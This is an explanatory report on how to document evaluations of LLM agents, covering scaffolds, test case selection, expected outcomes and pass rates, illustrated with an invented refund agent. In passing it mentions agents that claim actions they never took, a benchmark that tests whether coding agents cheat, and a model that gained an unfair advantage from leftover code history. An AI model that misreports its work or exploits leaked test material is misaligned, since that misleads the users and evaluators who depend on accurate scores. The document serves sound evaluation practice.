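# How to document an evaluation of an LLM agent: test cases, evaluators, expected outcomes and pass rates

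## What an agent evaluation consists of and who reads the write-up

An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and operate business software. An agent evaluation gives the agent a set of tasks with defined conditions for success and scores what happened. The people who act on the score usually haven't watched the runs, so they have to work out from the write-up alone what the agent attempted, what counted as success, and whether the score can support the decision they want to base on it.

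Testing an agent is harder than testing a chatbot's answer to a single question, which the tester can compare with a correct answer. An agent looks things up, changes records and reacts to what it finds, so an early mistake can ruin later steps. The agent may also misreport what it did in its final message.

### The parts of an evaluation

Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of an agent that books flights. The *model* in such an agent produces text, some of which requests actions, such as a search for seats on Friday. The *scaffold* is the software around the model. It supplies the instructions and tools, carries out the requested actions, returns the results to the model, and stops when the agent finishes or hits a limit. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on. Here it is a copy of an airline's reservation system with its database,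 and perhaps a simulated customer whose lines a second language model writes.

A *test case* is one task with a defined starting situation and defined conditions for success. In a flight-booking task, for example, the starting situation might include flights with available seats and a customer who wants one, and success requires that a reservation exist at the end. One attempt at the task is a *trial*, and the full record of the attempt, including messages, tool calls and tool results, is the *transcript*. The *final state* is the state of the environment when the trial ends. Anthropic looks for the result in the database rather than in the agent's message, because the transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked" when the database contains no reservation.

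The *evaluator* scores the trial. It can be a short program that queries the database, a language model that follows written criteria (an *LLM judge*), or a person, and a test case may need more than one evaluator. For a sample refund task, Anthropic combines a check that the refund went through, an LLM judge's verdict on whether the agent showed empathy, and a limit of ten turns. The *suite* is the full set of test cases, and the *pass rate* is the share of trials that succeed.

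People use these terms differently. Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness", but an "evaluation harness" is the infrastructure that runs the tests and collects the scores. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies, uses "evaluation" for a set of tests. It notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. A write-up needs its own definitions, even if they take up only half a page.

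From here on, this report uses a second example, a refund agent for an online shop. The shop and all its figures are invented. The agent reads a customer's request, looks up the order and the shop's refund policy, and then pays the refund, refuses it or hands the case to a person. A correct refusal counts as a success, and a payment that breaks the policy counts as a failure even if the customer is happy.

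| Part | In the refund agent's evaluation |
|---|---|
| Model | One version of one language model |
| Scaffold | The shop's instructions to the model, the tools for looking up orders and policy, paying and handing over, and the limits on a trial |
| Environment | A test copy of the order records, the policy and the payment system |
| Test case | One request about one order, with a written statement of what should happen |
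| Trial | One attempt to deal with that request |
| Transcript | The request, each lookup with its result, each action, and the reply to the customer |
| Final state | What the payment and handover records contain afterwards |
| Evaluator | A program that checks those records, or an LLM judge or a person who reads the reply |
| Suite | All the requests together |

### What "92% passed" leaves out

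An agent's result, such as "92% passed", applies to one combination of model, scaffold, environment, test cases and evaluator. Changing any of these can change the result. The figure may not be an ordinary pass rate, since some authors report the chance of at least one success in several attempts (pass@k) or of success in all of them (pass^k).

The clearest case comes from CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in which an agent must reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In late 2025, the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 on it in the team's own standard scaffold, and the model scored 42%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the same model scored 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming work. The team also checked suspect failures by hand. In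 eight tasks, either the instructions were ambiguous or the evaluator was at fault, for instance because it rejected correct answers over tiny rounding differences. The team removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. These corrections raised the score to 95% without any change to the model.

The older Claude Opus 4.1, by contrast, scored lower in Claude Code than in the team's scaffold. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists it at 42% and 51% respectively. The gap is four tasks and each score comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance. A jump of 36 points is much harder to explain by chance.

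Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, it often matters more than the choice of model. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, six leading models in one standard scaffold scored within 4.9 points of each other, while Claude Opus 4.5 alone gained 9.5 points by moving from that scaffold to Claude Code. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, object that almost all such comparisons rest on a single run. They tested seven models in three scaffolds, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, and so did repeating a run unchanged. They found larger effects for particular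 pairings of model and scaffold. One scaffold scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one model, and 14 points above one of them with another model.

Liu and Han have the better design, because nobody can tell a scaffold effect from chance without repeated runs. Even with their result, a write-up should still name the scaffold, because if the direction of the effect depends on the model, a reader who does not know the scaffold cannot correct for it. Evidence from customer service, the refund agent's domain, is more limited. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that on 15 retail tasks, changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 0.267, or four tasks. Chance variation alone came to about two tasks.

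The environment can affect scores just as much. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* kept the model, scaffold and tasks fixed and varied only the computing resources available to the agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the agent scored 6 points higher under the most generous setting than under the strictest. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, and the rest from approaches that tight limits had ruled out, such as installing large software libraries, so the two settings were not quite testing the same skill. Environment problems can also reduce the number of cases run. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* mentions that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of infrastructure difficulties.

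Test cases can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the set that Zhang and colleagues use above, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so correct work fails, and others check so little that an incomplete repair passes. Leading models had reached 80.3% on the same tasks. If both figures are right, at least a tenth of the suite consisted of broken tasks that agents passed.

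Even after the team fixes all of this, the score can still change when they run the suite again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified and found a difference of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst runs. Some variation remained even when they set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. Scores on individual tasks can vary widely. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, reports one model whose score on a single task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 over three runs, although each run began from an identical state.

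Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe trying, as readers, to decide which of two reports to cite. The reports covered nominally the same model and the same benchmark, but their scores were about ten points apart. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, the two researchers still could not decide. The scaffolds differed, and the official one had changed version in the meantime.

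### Capability suites and regression suites

Even a fully specified 92% pass rate can be good or bad, depending on what the suite is for. A capability suite measures what an agent can do, using tasks the agent struggles with. Anthropic advises that it start at a low pass rate to leave room for improvement. At 92%, the few cases the agent still fails are either very hard or faulty, and a much better agent would score only slightly higher.

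A regression suite contains cases that the agent already handles, and the team reruns it after each change to check that the agent still handles them. The pass rate should be close to 100%, so a rate of 92% probably means that something has stopped working.

Once the agent passes a capability case dependably, the team can add it to the regression suite to check, in Anthropic's words, "Can we still do this reliably?" The refund agent's team might first use orders that fall under two conflicting policy rules as capability cases and, months later, treat any failure on them as a sign of regression. A write-up should report a separate pass rate for each suite, because in a pooled figure, progress on difficult requests can hide that the agent has begun to mishandle simple ones.

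### Where the write-up comes from

Software testers have written such documents for decades. IEEE issued its standard 829 on test documentation in 1983, and the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series later replaced the last edition (IEEE, 2008). Part 3 of the series (ISO, 2021) covers the test plan, test case specification, environment requirements, execution log, incident reports and completion report. An agent evaluation needs nearly all of these, and ISO (2025) has since published a specification on applying the series to AI systems. The older templates have a place for a test's actual result, but no separate heading for repeated attempts at one case or for the share that succeeded. In machine learning, datasheets describe datasets and model cards describe trained models. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that neither covers what happened when a model was run as an agent, including which scaffold and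 tools it had, what made it stop, which environment it worked in and which version of the evaluator scored it. Their audit found that benchmark papers often omit these details too.

### The readers and their questions

ISO (2021) intends its test templates mainly for testers, test managers, developers and project managers, most of whom can talk in person to whoever ran the tests. A write-up of an agent evaluation has a wider readership. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports.

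The person who approves a release wants to know whether the agent reached the required pass rate and whether the remaining failures are tolerable. For the shop's refund agent, ten needless handovers to staff lower the pass rate as much as ten payments to people with no claim, but the handovers take up some staff time, while the payments lose the shop money.

Someone who inherits the agent a year later and wants to switch it to a newer model has to rerun the test suite and decide whether a different score reflects the new model or some other change. To do that, they need the exact versions and settings from the original evaluation. They also need to know why each test case is there, because someone will eventually want to delete one that looks odd.

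A buyer wants to know whether the agent can handle requests from their own customers, which may look nothing like the seller's test cases. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) lists cost per solved task, time to completion and the amount of oversight needed as other things that matter to someone choosing a coding agent for daily work. Readers can't work out any of these from a score listed beside a model's name.

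A buyer wants to know how the whole agent performs, but another researcher often wants to know about the model, apart from the scaffold. According to Zhang and colleagues, people read the same score as a property of the model, the benchmark or the whole agent, and only the last reading is well defined. For the researcher, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing the same models in several scaffolds and reporting how far the conclusions change. Its measure of how similarly scaffolds rank models was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on a set of web-browsing tasks, with wide uncertainty around the lower figure. It would be risky to repeat a ranking on those web-browsing tasks that came from a single scaffold.

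The auditor has to check the result without taking the team's word for it, and asks whether the records support each number and whether any trials are missing. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep the full logs of the agent and of any LLM judge that scored it, along with the model version and settings. An auditor of the refund agent could then pick a trial the team counted as a pass, read its transcript, and check the saved payment records for the refund the agent told the customer it had made.

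## Stating the purpose and justifying the choice of test cases

A write-up should begin by stating the decision the evaluation will inform, because cases that suit one decision may be useless for another. The refund agent's team wants to know whether the agent can handle live requests without staff checking each one, so the cases have to resemble the requests customers send. If the team only wanted to choose between two models, it could use much harder cases, because it would only need to know which model did better.

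NAAIMES tells evaluators to write down the purpose of an evaluation before they build or run anything. Carro, Burnell and colleagues observe in *PREP-Eval* (2026), their protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, that many evaluators skip this step and start with what to measure. The protocol separates a project's goal from its technical objectives. In one of its examples, a comparison of two face recognition systems, the goal is to find out whether a new technique is better than the old one, worse, or no different. The technical objectives list the error measures, the groups of people to compare, and conditions such as lighting and movement. Someone who reads only the technical objectives can check that the team measured everything listed, but can't tell whether those were the right things to measure.

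### From the decision to the claim

The claim is the sentence that the team hopes the results will support. For the refund agent, it could be "Given a customer's written request about one order, the agent does what the refund policy requires." The phrase "does what the refund policy requires" needs a definition, and here it means that the payment and handover records are correct when the trial ends.

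NAAIMES also asks evaluators to list what they leave out, and to measure skills separately if a single score would mix them together. Microsoft's *Agent evaluation overview* is a good starting point for the list, as it names five things that tests like these don't replace: safety and ethics reviews, content moderation, security testing, research with users, and tests of speed and reliability. The refund team states in its write-up that it doesn't test response times, customer satisfaction, or attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions. Otherwise a manager could take a good pass rate as a sign that the agent is secure.

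Each group of cases then needs a sentence that links it to the claim. For example, the refund suite includes 15 incomplete or unclear requests because the claim covers real customer messages, which may lack order numbers.

A mismatch between claim and cases can be hard to spot. Carro and colleagues rework in their own format a study of CHOPS, a customer service agent from Tsinghua University. The study aimed to show whether language models can improve or replace human customer service. The researchers had sound reasons for rejecting existing datasets. Some tested mainly reading comprehension, others tested the use of large collections of tools, and the customer service ones lacked the internal guides and systems that such an agent works with. So they built their own dataset from questions to a non-profit physics education platform, and extended it by hand and with language models. Carro and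 colleagues consider these questions representative of broader challenges in customer service, which seems generous. Questions about a physics competition differ from refund requests, and nothing in the selection shows that success with one carries over to the other, so the cases support a claim only about that platform.

AI developers often don't explain in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models, how their test cases relate to the purpose of the evaluation. Carro and colleagues found very little in recent cards from the largest developers about why the developers chose their benchmarks, or whether they ran others and left them out. The usual justification is that a benchmark is popular. Popularity makes scores easy to compare, but it is no reason to think that the benchmark fits the decision.

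### The plan written before the runs

PREP-Eval divides an evaluation into six phases, and the first three come before the agent runs. The team first writes down its goals, technical objectives, resources and constraints. It then reviews existing methods, picks one or designs its own, gives its reasons, and decides how to analyze the results. In the third phase, it turns these decisions into a project plan and *pre-registers* the plan by filing a copy somewhere that records the date. The team then collects data, analyzes it, draws conclusions, and files a report that explains any departures from the plan.

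The dated copy of the plan guards against dropping test cases because the agent failed them, which even honest teams are tempted to do. If the refund agent fails most of the unclear requests, its developers may decide, perhaps correctly, that those requests were unrealistic. But if the plan already includes the requests, the developers have to explain in writing why they dropped them, and readers can judge the explanation.

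Pre-registration need not be public. Carro and colleagues accept a version control system, which software teams already use to record every change to their code. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, registered its inclusion criteria and analysis plan on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, before the paper was posted, and it lists its departures from the plan. For a release decision, the plan needs to be dated before the first scored run, because a team that writes it later can fit it to the results.

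The worked examples in PREP-Eval don't show that the protocol improves evaluations, because five of the six apply it in retrospect to finished studies and the sixth is hypothetical. The better evidence comes from fields such as medicine and psychology, where pre-registration tends to reduce false positives, according to Carro and colleagues. They also advise against using the protocol for very short timelines, pure exploration, and routine evaluations with settled methods. A regression suite that runs after every change is routine in this sense, but an evaluation used to decide whether to let an agent pay out money is not.

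*Designing Evaluation Sets, Metrics, and the Evaluation Blueprint*, a Microsoft training session (Beldjilali and Yıldırım, 2026), describes how a product team came to need such a plan. The team's agent gives new employees access to customer management software. Yıldırım started with three scenarios in which everything goes smoothly, kept finding gaps, and ended up with 15. "I had no way to justify WHY these 15," Yıldırım recalls. Reviewers asked questions that the team couldn't answer, and an engineer who took over the work would have had to start again.

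Their remedy is an *Evaluation Design Document*, with a template of 11 sections. The first three cover purpose and scope, the agent and its risks, and the evaluation strategy. The other eight cover the individual cases, the datasets, the tools, the criteria for release, the people responsible, reporting, later improvements and appendices. The team filled in the sections in this order, so it had to name the risks before it specified the cases. For this agent, the risks included personal data in emails, users assigned to the wrong business unit, and setups that fail without anyone noticing. If a scenario doesn't trace back to a risk, the team cuts it or adds the missing risk first.

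This is good advice, but the labels are weaker evidence than they seem. The team had 15 scenarios before the exercise and 15 after it, now marked R-01 to R-08. It is easy to find a risk that fits an existing case. Starting from the risks and looking for cases is more revealing, because a risk without a case is a gap in the suite. The team does track the share of risks with at least one case. The presenters give no figures on whether the agent improved as a result.

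### Where the cases come from

Once the risks are listed, someone still has to find or write the test cases. Microsoft's *Agent Evaluation in Copilot Studio*, a guide for people who build agents with the company's tools, recommends drawing them from past interactions, known failures, subject experts and AI-generated prompts. Written requirements and risk analysis are also good sources, though every source will miss some cases.

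| Source | What the cases represent | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests | What customers ask, in their own words and proportions | Situations that have not come up yet |
| Past failures | Weaknesses that have already caused trouble | Failures that nobody noticed, and performance on a normal day |
| Written requirements | The rules that the agent should follow | Unwritten rules, and how often each rule matters |
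| Risk analysis | Rare events that would do a lot of damage | Dangers that nobody on the team thought of |
| Expert writing | Exceptions and unwritten practice | The way ordinary customers express themselves |
| Model-generated cases | Many variants of the material in the model's prompt | Whatever that material leaves out |

Real requests can be much less tidy than the ones people write for tests. *RealSWE* (2026) compares 718 real requests to coding agents with the problems in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Of the real requests, 64.2% contained only a problem statement, compared with 2.5% of the benchmark problems. Steps for reproducing the fault appeared in 8.9% of the real requests and 66.9% of the benchmark problems. The researchers conclude that benchmarks probably overestimate coding agents' performance in practice. Customers of an online shop are unlikely to write more thorough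 requests than programmers do. Microsoft advises builders of workplace agents to test with vague phrasing, partial information and mixed intentions.

Beldjilali and Yıldırım point out that nobody can collect real requests to an agent before people use it. They worked with four made-up users, whose accounts they could disable or strip of licenses. The refund team can do better, because the shop's staff already answer refund requests. It can use those requests as test cases, removing names and addresses but keeping the spelling mistakes.

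Anthropic suggests looking for past failures in the bug tracker and support queue, and prioritizing those that affect users most. Microsoft wants every problem found in production to become a test case, and Beldjilali and Yıldırım's team gives itself 48 hours to add one. But Anthropic notes that user feedback is sparse, self-selected, and skewed toward severe problems. A customer who receives too large a refund, for example, may never report it. And since these cases were chosen because an agent failed them, the pass rate on them is a poor estimate of how often customers get the right result.

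With written requirements, the team can go through the refund policy clause by clause. Anthropic points out that two engineers may read the same specification differently, and writing a test case forces them to resolve the difference. But a case can touch on a rule without testing it. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) warns that a test written from requirements can pass while omitting meaningful checks, so the researchers count, among other things, how many deliberately planted faults the tests catch. The refund team could similarly delete one rule at a time from a copy of the policy that the agent reads and check whether any case fails.

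Language models can generate many test cases, but only from the material they are given. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, can generate ten questions from an agent's description, instructions and capabilities, or up to 100 from its knowledge sources or topics. If the refund agent's instructions omit a rule about gift cards, questions generated from them probably won't test that rule.

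Tests generated from an agent's past behavior can turn its mistakes into the standard for later versions. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a tool that builds functional tests by replaying workflows the agent has already performed. It takes the criteria for success and failure from the original conversation, including values such as prices. If the agent quoted the wrong price the first time, the test would fail a later version that quoted the right one. These tests can detect changes in behavior, but somebody has to check whether the original behavior was correct.

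It also matters who writes the tests. In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025), programs that agents had built passed 93.14% of the tests that the same agents wrote during development, but only 59.66% of the tests from a separate agent. These were tests of software, so the gap may not be the same size in agent evaluations, but the likely cause still applies. Whoever misunderstands a requirement while building will probably misunderstand it again while testing. If a model generated the test cases, the write-up should therefore name the model, describe the material in its prompt, and identify the person who reviewed the cases.

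### Cases in which acting is wrong

If every case in a suite calls for the same action, an agent can pass by always taking it. When Anthropic built tests of web search for Claude.ai, using only questions that need a search would have favored a model that searches for almost everything. The team therefore included both questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from its own knowledge, such as who founded Apple. Striking the right balance still took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

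The equivalent mistake for the refund agent would be a suite of 60 valid refund requests, because an agent that paid everybody would score 100%. The real suite has 30 ordinary refunds, 15 incomplete or unclear requests, and 15 requests that the agent must refuse or hand over to staff. An agent that paid everybody would fail the last 15 and score at most 75%, while one that handed everything to staff would fail the 30 ordinary refunds and score at most 50%.

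The requests that the agent should refuse also have to be hard enough. If they all concern orders from another shop, the agent can pass without reading the policy. A request that meets every condition except one is a much better test.

### The selection record

Readers also need to know how the team chose the test cases. The team first records the population, which is the full set of requests it drew from, such as all refund emails the shop received in a stated period. It then records the sampling rule. It might draw at random within each type of request until it has enough, or it might pick requests that people remember. Memorable requests tend to be dramatic, and readers can allow for that only if they know the cases were chosen this way.

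A label such as "feature implementation" can't replace the rule for choosing test cases. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) covers five sets of coding tasks, three of which test whether an agent can implement a feature. FEA-Bench uses changes that add components such as functions, and gives the agent hints about their form. FeatBench uses changes to existing functions, and excludes any that add or delete a function. FeatureBench removes at least 100 lines from working software, and the agent has to restore what is missing. All three produce a score for "feature implementation", but an agent could do well on one and badly on another.

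Group sizes need an explanation when they differ from real proportions. Half of the refund suite consists of ordinary requests, but the share among real customers is probably higher. If it is 90%, an agent that handled every ordinary request and half of the others correctly would pass 75% of the suite but handle 95% of real requests correctly. The team has good reason to include extra difficult cases, because it could learn almost nothing from a handful. It should still report the proportion of ordinary requests both in the suite and among real customers. Beldjilali and Yıldırım recommend that common situations make up about 60% of a suite, but they don't explain the figure.

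Duplicates are easy to overlook. If a courier loses a van full of parcels, dozens of customers send nearly the same message, and a random sample may contain several of them. The team should keep one of these messages and record how it decided that two requests were the same.

The record should also list rejected cases, with reasons. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a test of whether coding agents cheat, uses a language model to alter existing tasks so that no honest solution can pass. The researchers ran the original correct solution and an empty one on the altered SWE-bench tasks, and removed any task that either solution passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with one kind of alteration and 3.4% of those with another. They also disclose that they did not check tasks from LiveCodeBench this way, as it lacks standard solutions. The rule was unlikely to favor one agent over another because they applied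 it to known solutions, not to the agents' results. Cases rejected after the runs deserve more suspicion, so a write-up should list them separately.

Every selection of test cases and every later change needs a date, because the shop may change its refund policy, which could turn a correct refusal into a mistake. Beldjilali and Yıldırım's team keeps its datasets under version control and logs the changes.

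The record should also state which test cases the developers have seen. If they rerun the same cases while adjusting the agent's instructions, they will fit the instructions to those cases, even unintentionally. Carro and colleagues suggest specifying in advance which tests will guide development and which the team will save for the finished system. The refund team uses separate practice requests for daily work and holds back the 60 cases for the release decision. Once the team has used a held-back case to improve the agent, that case becomes a practice case.

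The model may have seen the cases as well. NAAIMES warns that systems trained on a benchmark's contents, or even its format, may score higher than on unseen material, and it suggests keeping questions or answers private. A shop's old emails are unlikely to be on the public internet, but requests the team copied from a help forum may well be. Cases can also reach the agent after training, such as when a developer pastes one into its instructions as an example. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading code history left over from earlier trials. If the team can't rule out exposure, it should write that down. Carro and colleagues found no mention of a check for training exposure in the CHOPS study.

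### How many cases, and of which kinds

Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures a great start. It argues that changes to a young agent tend to have large effects, which a small suite can detect. A mature agent may need more and harder cases to detect smaller effects. Microsoft's overview recommends 20 to 50 cases for a prototype, 50 to 100 before production and more than 100 in production, but gives no reason for these numbers. Another Microsoft page, *Organize test categories and iterate on evaluation*, proposes 10 to 20 cases in the first two weeks, 40 to 60 in the next two, and 80 to 100 by the sixth week. A third page, *Review the agent evaluation checklist*, starts with one prompt for each key scenario.

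These are rules of thumb, and none comes with a supporting study. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but it applies to developers who want to know whether a change helped. The number of cases needed for a release decision depends on the required pass rate and how much uncertainty the team can accept. A single case changes the pass rate by five percentage points in a suite of 20, and by almost seven in the refund agent's group of 15 refusals. Microsoft's Copilot Studio guide says that "coverage matters more than volume" and that a dozen good cases are a better start than hundreds of mediocre ones.

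Microsoft organizes test coverage into four categories according to what a failure would mean. *Core* cases are regression tests for essential functions. *Variations* present the same scenarios in different words or circumstances, and a failure suggests that the agent depends on particular phrasings. *Architecture* cases isolate one component, such as a tool or document search, to show where a fault lies. *Edge cases* are unusual or hostile requests, and failures call for better safeguards.

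Microsoft's example suite has 108 cases for an assistant that answers employees' questions. Eighteen are core cases and 45 are variations on them, so the suite covers far fewer than 108 separate situations. A write-up should give both the number of cases and the number of separate situations. Someone should also check that each variation still has the same correct answer. Microsoft lists "What's my vacation balance?" as a rephrasing of "How many PTO days do I get per year?", but an employee who has already taken a week off should get different answers to the two.

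The four categories help developers see what to fix. A manager approving a release is more likely to ask which customers the agent fails, so the refund team groups its cases by what the agent should do.

### The refund agent's 60 cases

A coverage table lists the groups, their sizes and sources, and the part of the claim that each one tests. This is the one for the invented refund agent:

| Group | Cases | What the requests look like | Main sources | What the group tests |
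|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refunds | 30 | Complete requests that the policy allows, for different products and payment methods | Real requests | The agent pays when it should |
| Incomplete or unclear requests | 15 | No order number, two orders that could fit, or a complaint that never quite asks for a refund | Real requests, with some additions by support staff | The agent finds out what it needs before it acts |
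| Requests to refuse or hand over | 15 | Requests that break a rule, concern someone else's order, or need a decision by staff | Policy clauses, past mistakes and the risk list | The agent does not pay when it shouldn't |
| Total | 60 | | | |

The team can look for gaps by comparing the table with a general checklist, such as the one in *Organize test categories and iterate on evaluation*. That checklist calls for at least one case for every tool, and for cases that cover error handling, ambiguous requests, handovers, privacy and requests outside the agent's remit. The refund suite uses every tool but has no case in which the payment system is down. The team can add one or list this among the exclusions.

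Each case also needs its own record. Beldjilali and Yıldırım's template has fields for the ability under test, priority, input, expected output, success criteria, evaluation method, dataset and owner. Oddly, their sample record has no field for the risk that justifies the case, although that was the question their reviewers had asked. The refund team includes the reason:

| Field | Case 47 |
|---|---|
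| Group | Requests to refuse or hand over |
| Request | "Hi, the blue jacket doesn't fit after all, never worn. Can I get my money back?" |
| Starting situation | The shop delivered the jacket 41 days ago. The policy allows refunds for unworn clothes within 30 days of delivery. The order meets every other condition. |
| What should happen | The agent makes no payment, refuses the refund and gives the reason. |
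| Reason for inclusion | The risk list includes payments after the deadline. The request is friendly and plausible, and only the delivery date rules it out. |
| Source | A real email to the shop, with the customer's details removed and the order recreated in the test system |
| Paired case | Case 12 has the same request and order, but delivery was 9 days ago, so the agent must pay. |
| Possible exposure | The request is not in the agent's instructions or the practice set, and the team knows of no public copy. |
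| Owner and version | Support team, version 1, dated before the first scored run |

The two cases differ only in the delivery date. An agent that ignores the date will treat both alike and fail one of them. If the shop later extends the deadline to 60 days, the agent should pay in case 47 as well. The suite's maintainer can see from the record that the case needs a new delivery date, and that deleting it would leave late requests untested.

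## Writing down the expected outcome of each test case

In case 47, the late request about the blue jacket, the agent should make no payment, refuse the refund and give the reason. That isn't precise enough to score a trial, because the agent might refuse the refund but offer store credit or hand the customer to staff. Somebody has to decide whether those responses count as successes, preferably before seeing what the agent does.

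The decision belongs in the *expected outcome*, the written statement of what must be true after a trial for it to count as a success. A team in a hurry might write this for case 47:

> The agent handles the late request correctly and politely.

One reviewer could pass the offer of store credit as good service, and another could fail it as a breach of policy. A team that wants to avoid such arguments may overcorrect:

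> The agent looks up the order, then looks up the policy, and replies: "Sorry, our 30-day return period has ended."

This version fails an agent that reads the policy first or words the refusal differently. It also doesn't mention payments, so an agent could send the right reply, pay the refund anyway, and pass.

### What an expected outcome can specify

Most test cases need several conditions, which can take different forms:

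| Form | Example for the refund agent | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | The payment records contain one refund for this order, equal to the price paid | Trusting the agent's message instead of the records |
| Answer | The reply gives the correct reason for a refusal | Accepting only one wording or format |
| Set of acceptable results | If two orders fit the request, the agent may ask the customer or settle the question from the order history | Listing only the result that the writer thought of |
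| Forbidden action | The agent pays nothing on any other order | Checking only the order in the request |
| Required step | The agent checks who placed the order before it pays | Prescribing steps that make no difference |

A program can check a final state by comparing the records with the expected ones. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the comparison accept every state a successful agent could reach and include records the agent should have left alone. It also recommends making the expected state complex enough that an agent can't reach it by accident. OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary computer programs, checks only the parts of the system that each task concerns, so an agent could do damage elsewhere and still pass. The refund agent's evaluator should compare all the payment records before and after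 the trial.

A question that looks precise can still have more than one correct answer. One task in BIRD, a benchmark in which agents write database queries, is to find the name, independence year and surface area of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, a reasonable query could return both or only one. The writer of the test case can accept either result or state in the task how to handle ties.

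Numerical answers need a tolerance that allows for rounding. CORE-Bench ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. When all three runs gave the same number, the interval shrank to that number, and the evaluator rejected answers that differed from it only by rounding. Anthropic mentions an answer of 96.12 that failed because the expected value was 96.124991….

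These faults had been there from the start, but according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, scoring errors were much less apparent when the team built the benchmark because the best agents scored only about 20%. Claude Opus 4.5 also solved tasks by correct methods that the team hadn't expected. Its final score of 95% depends on regrading by hand, so it is comparable with an older agent's score only if someone has regraded that agent's answers too.

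### When to require particular steps

Anthropic advises against checking that an agent made certain tool calls in a certain order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. Scoring what the agent produced is usually better. For example, it makes no difference to the customer whether the refund agent reads the policy before or after it reads the customer's order.

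A step should have its own condition when a trial could end in the correct state and still be unacceptable. Suppose the agent pays a refund without checking who is asking, and the request happens to come from the real customer. The payment records are correct, but the agent may pay a stranger next time.

Anthropic's sample refund task requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than 100, and send a confirmation. But the sample doesn't specify whether the order matters, so an agent that issued the refund before verifying the customer's identity might pass. A better condition would require the identity check before any payment and leave everything else open.

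A well-chosen test case can sometimes replace a required step. For example, the refund suite includes requests about someone else's order. An agent that skips the identity check is likely to refund one of these orders and fail because the final state is wrong. These cases also catch an agent that runs the check but ignores the result, which a list of required tool calls would miss. The identity check is important enough that the team may want both the test cases and the required step. The write-up should give the reason for each required step, such as a policy clause or a legal duty, and the agent's instructions must include the step.

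### Partial credit and unexpectedly good solutions

A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Anthropic recommends giving partial credit to reflect this difference. Developers can also use partial credit to see where trials go wrong.

Partial credit can mislead a team deciding whether to release an agent. In case 47, an agent could read the policy, write a courteous reply and give the right deadline, but still pay the refund. Averaging the conditions would give it most of the credit even though it lost the shop's money. The refund team counts a trial as a success only if every condition holds, and reports the individual conditions separately. A team that prefers weighted scores should publish the weights and set the score to zero if the agent takes any forbidden action.

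An agent can also fail a test case by finding a better solution than the expected one. Claude Opus 4.5 did this on τ2-bench, which simulates customer service and requires the agent to follow a company's policy. In a flight-booking task, the model found a loophole in the policy. Anthropic reports that the trial counted as a failure although the solution was better for the customer. It may not have been better for the airline, which might welcome the loophole or want to close it, and the person who wrote the test case usually can't determine which.

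The same could happen in case 47. Suppose the agent finds a note on the order saying that the shop put the wrong size label on this batch of jackets, and pays the refund because the policy sets no deadline for faulty goods. The trial should stay on record as a failure, since the team set the expected outcome before the runs. The team then asks whoever owns the refund policy whether the agent was right. If the owner says it was, the team corrects the case, rescores every agent in the comparison, and reports both the old and new figures. Correcting only the trial that prompted the question would favor that agent over the others.

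### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Faulty expected outcomes are common even in well-known benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues collected 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI developers had used between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won academic awards. They drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from good practice in these benchmarks, known faults, advice on software testing, and their own experience.

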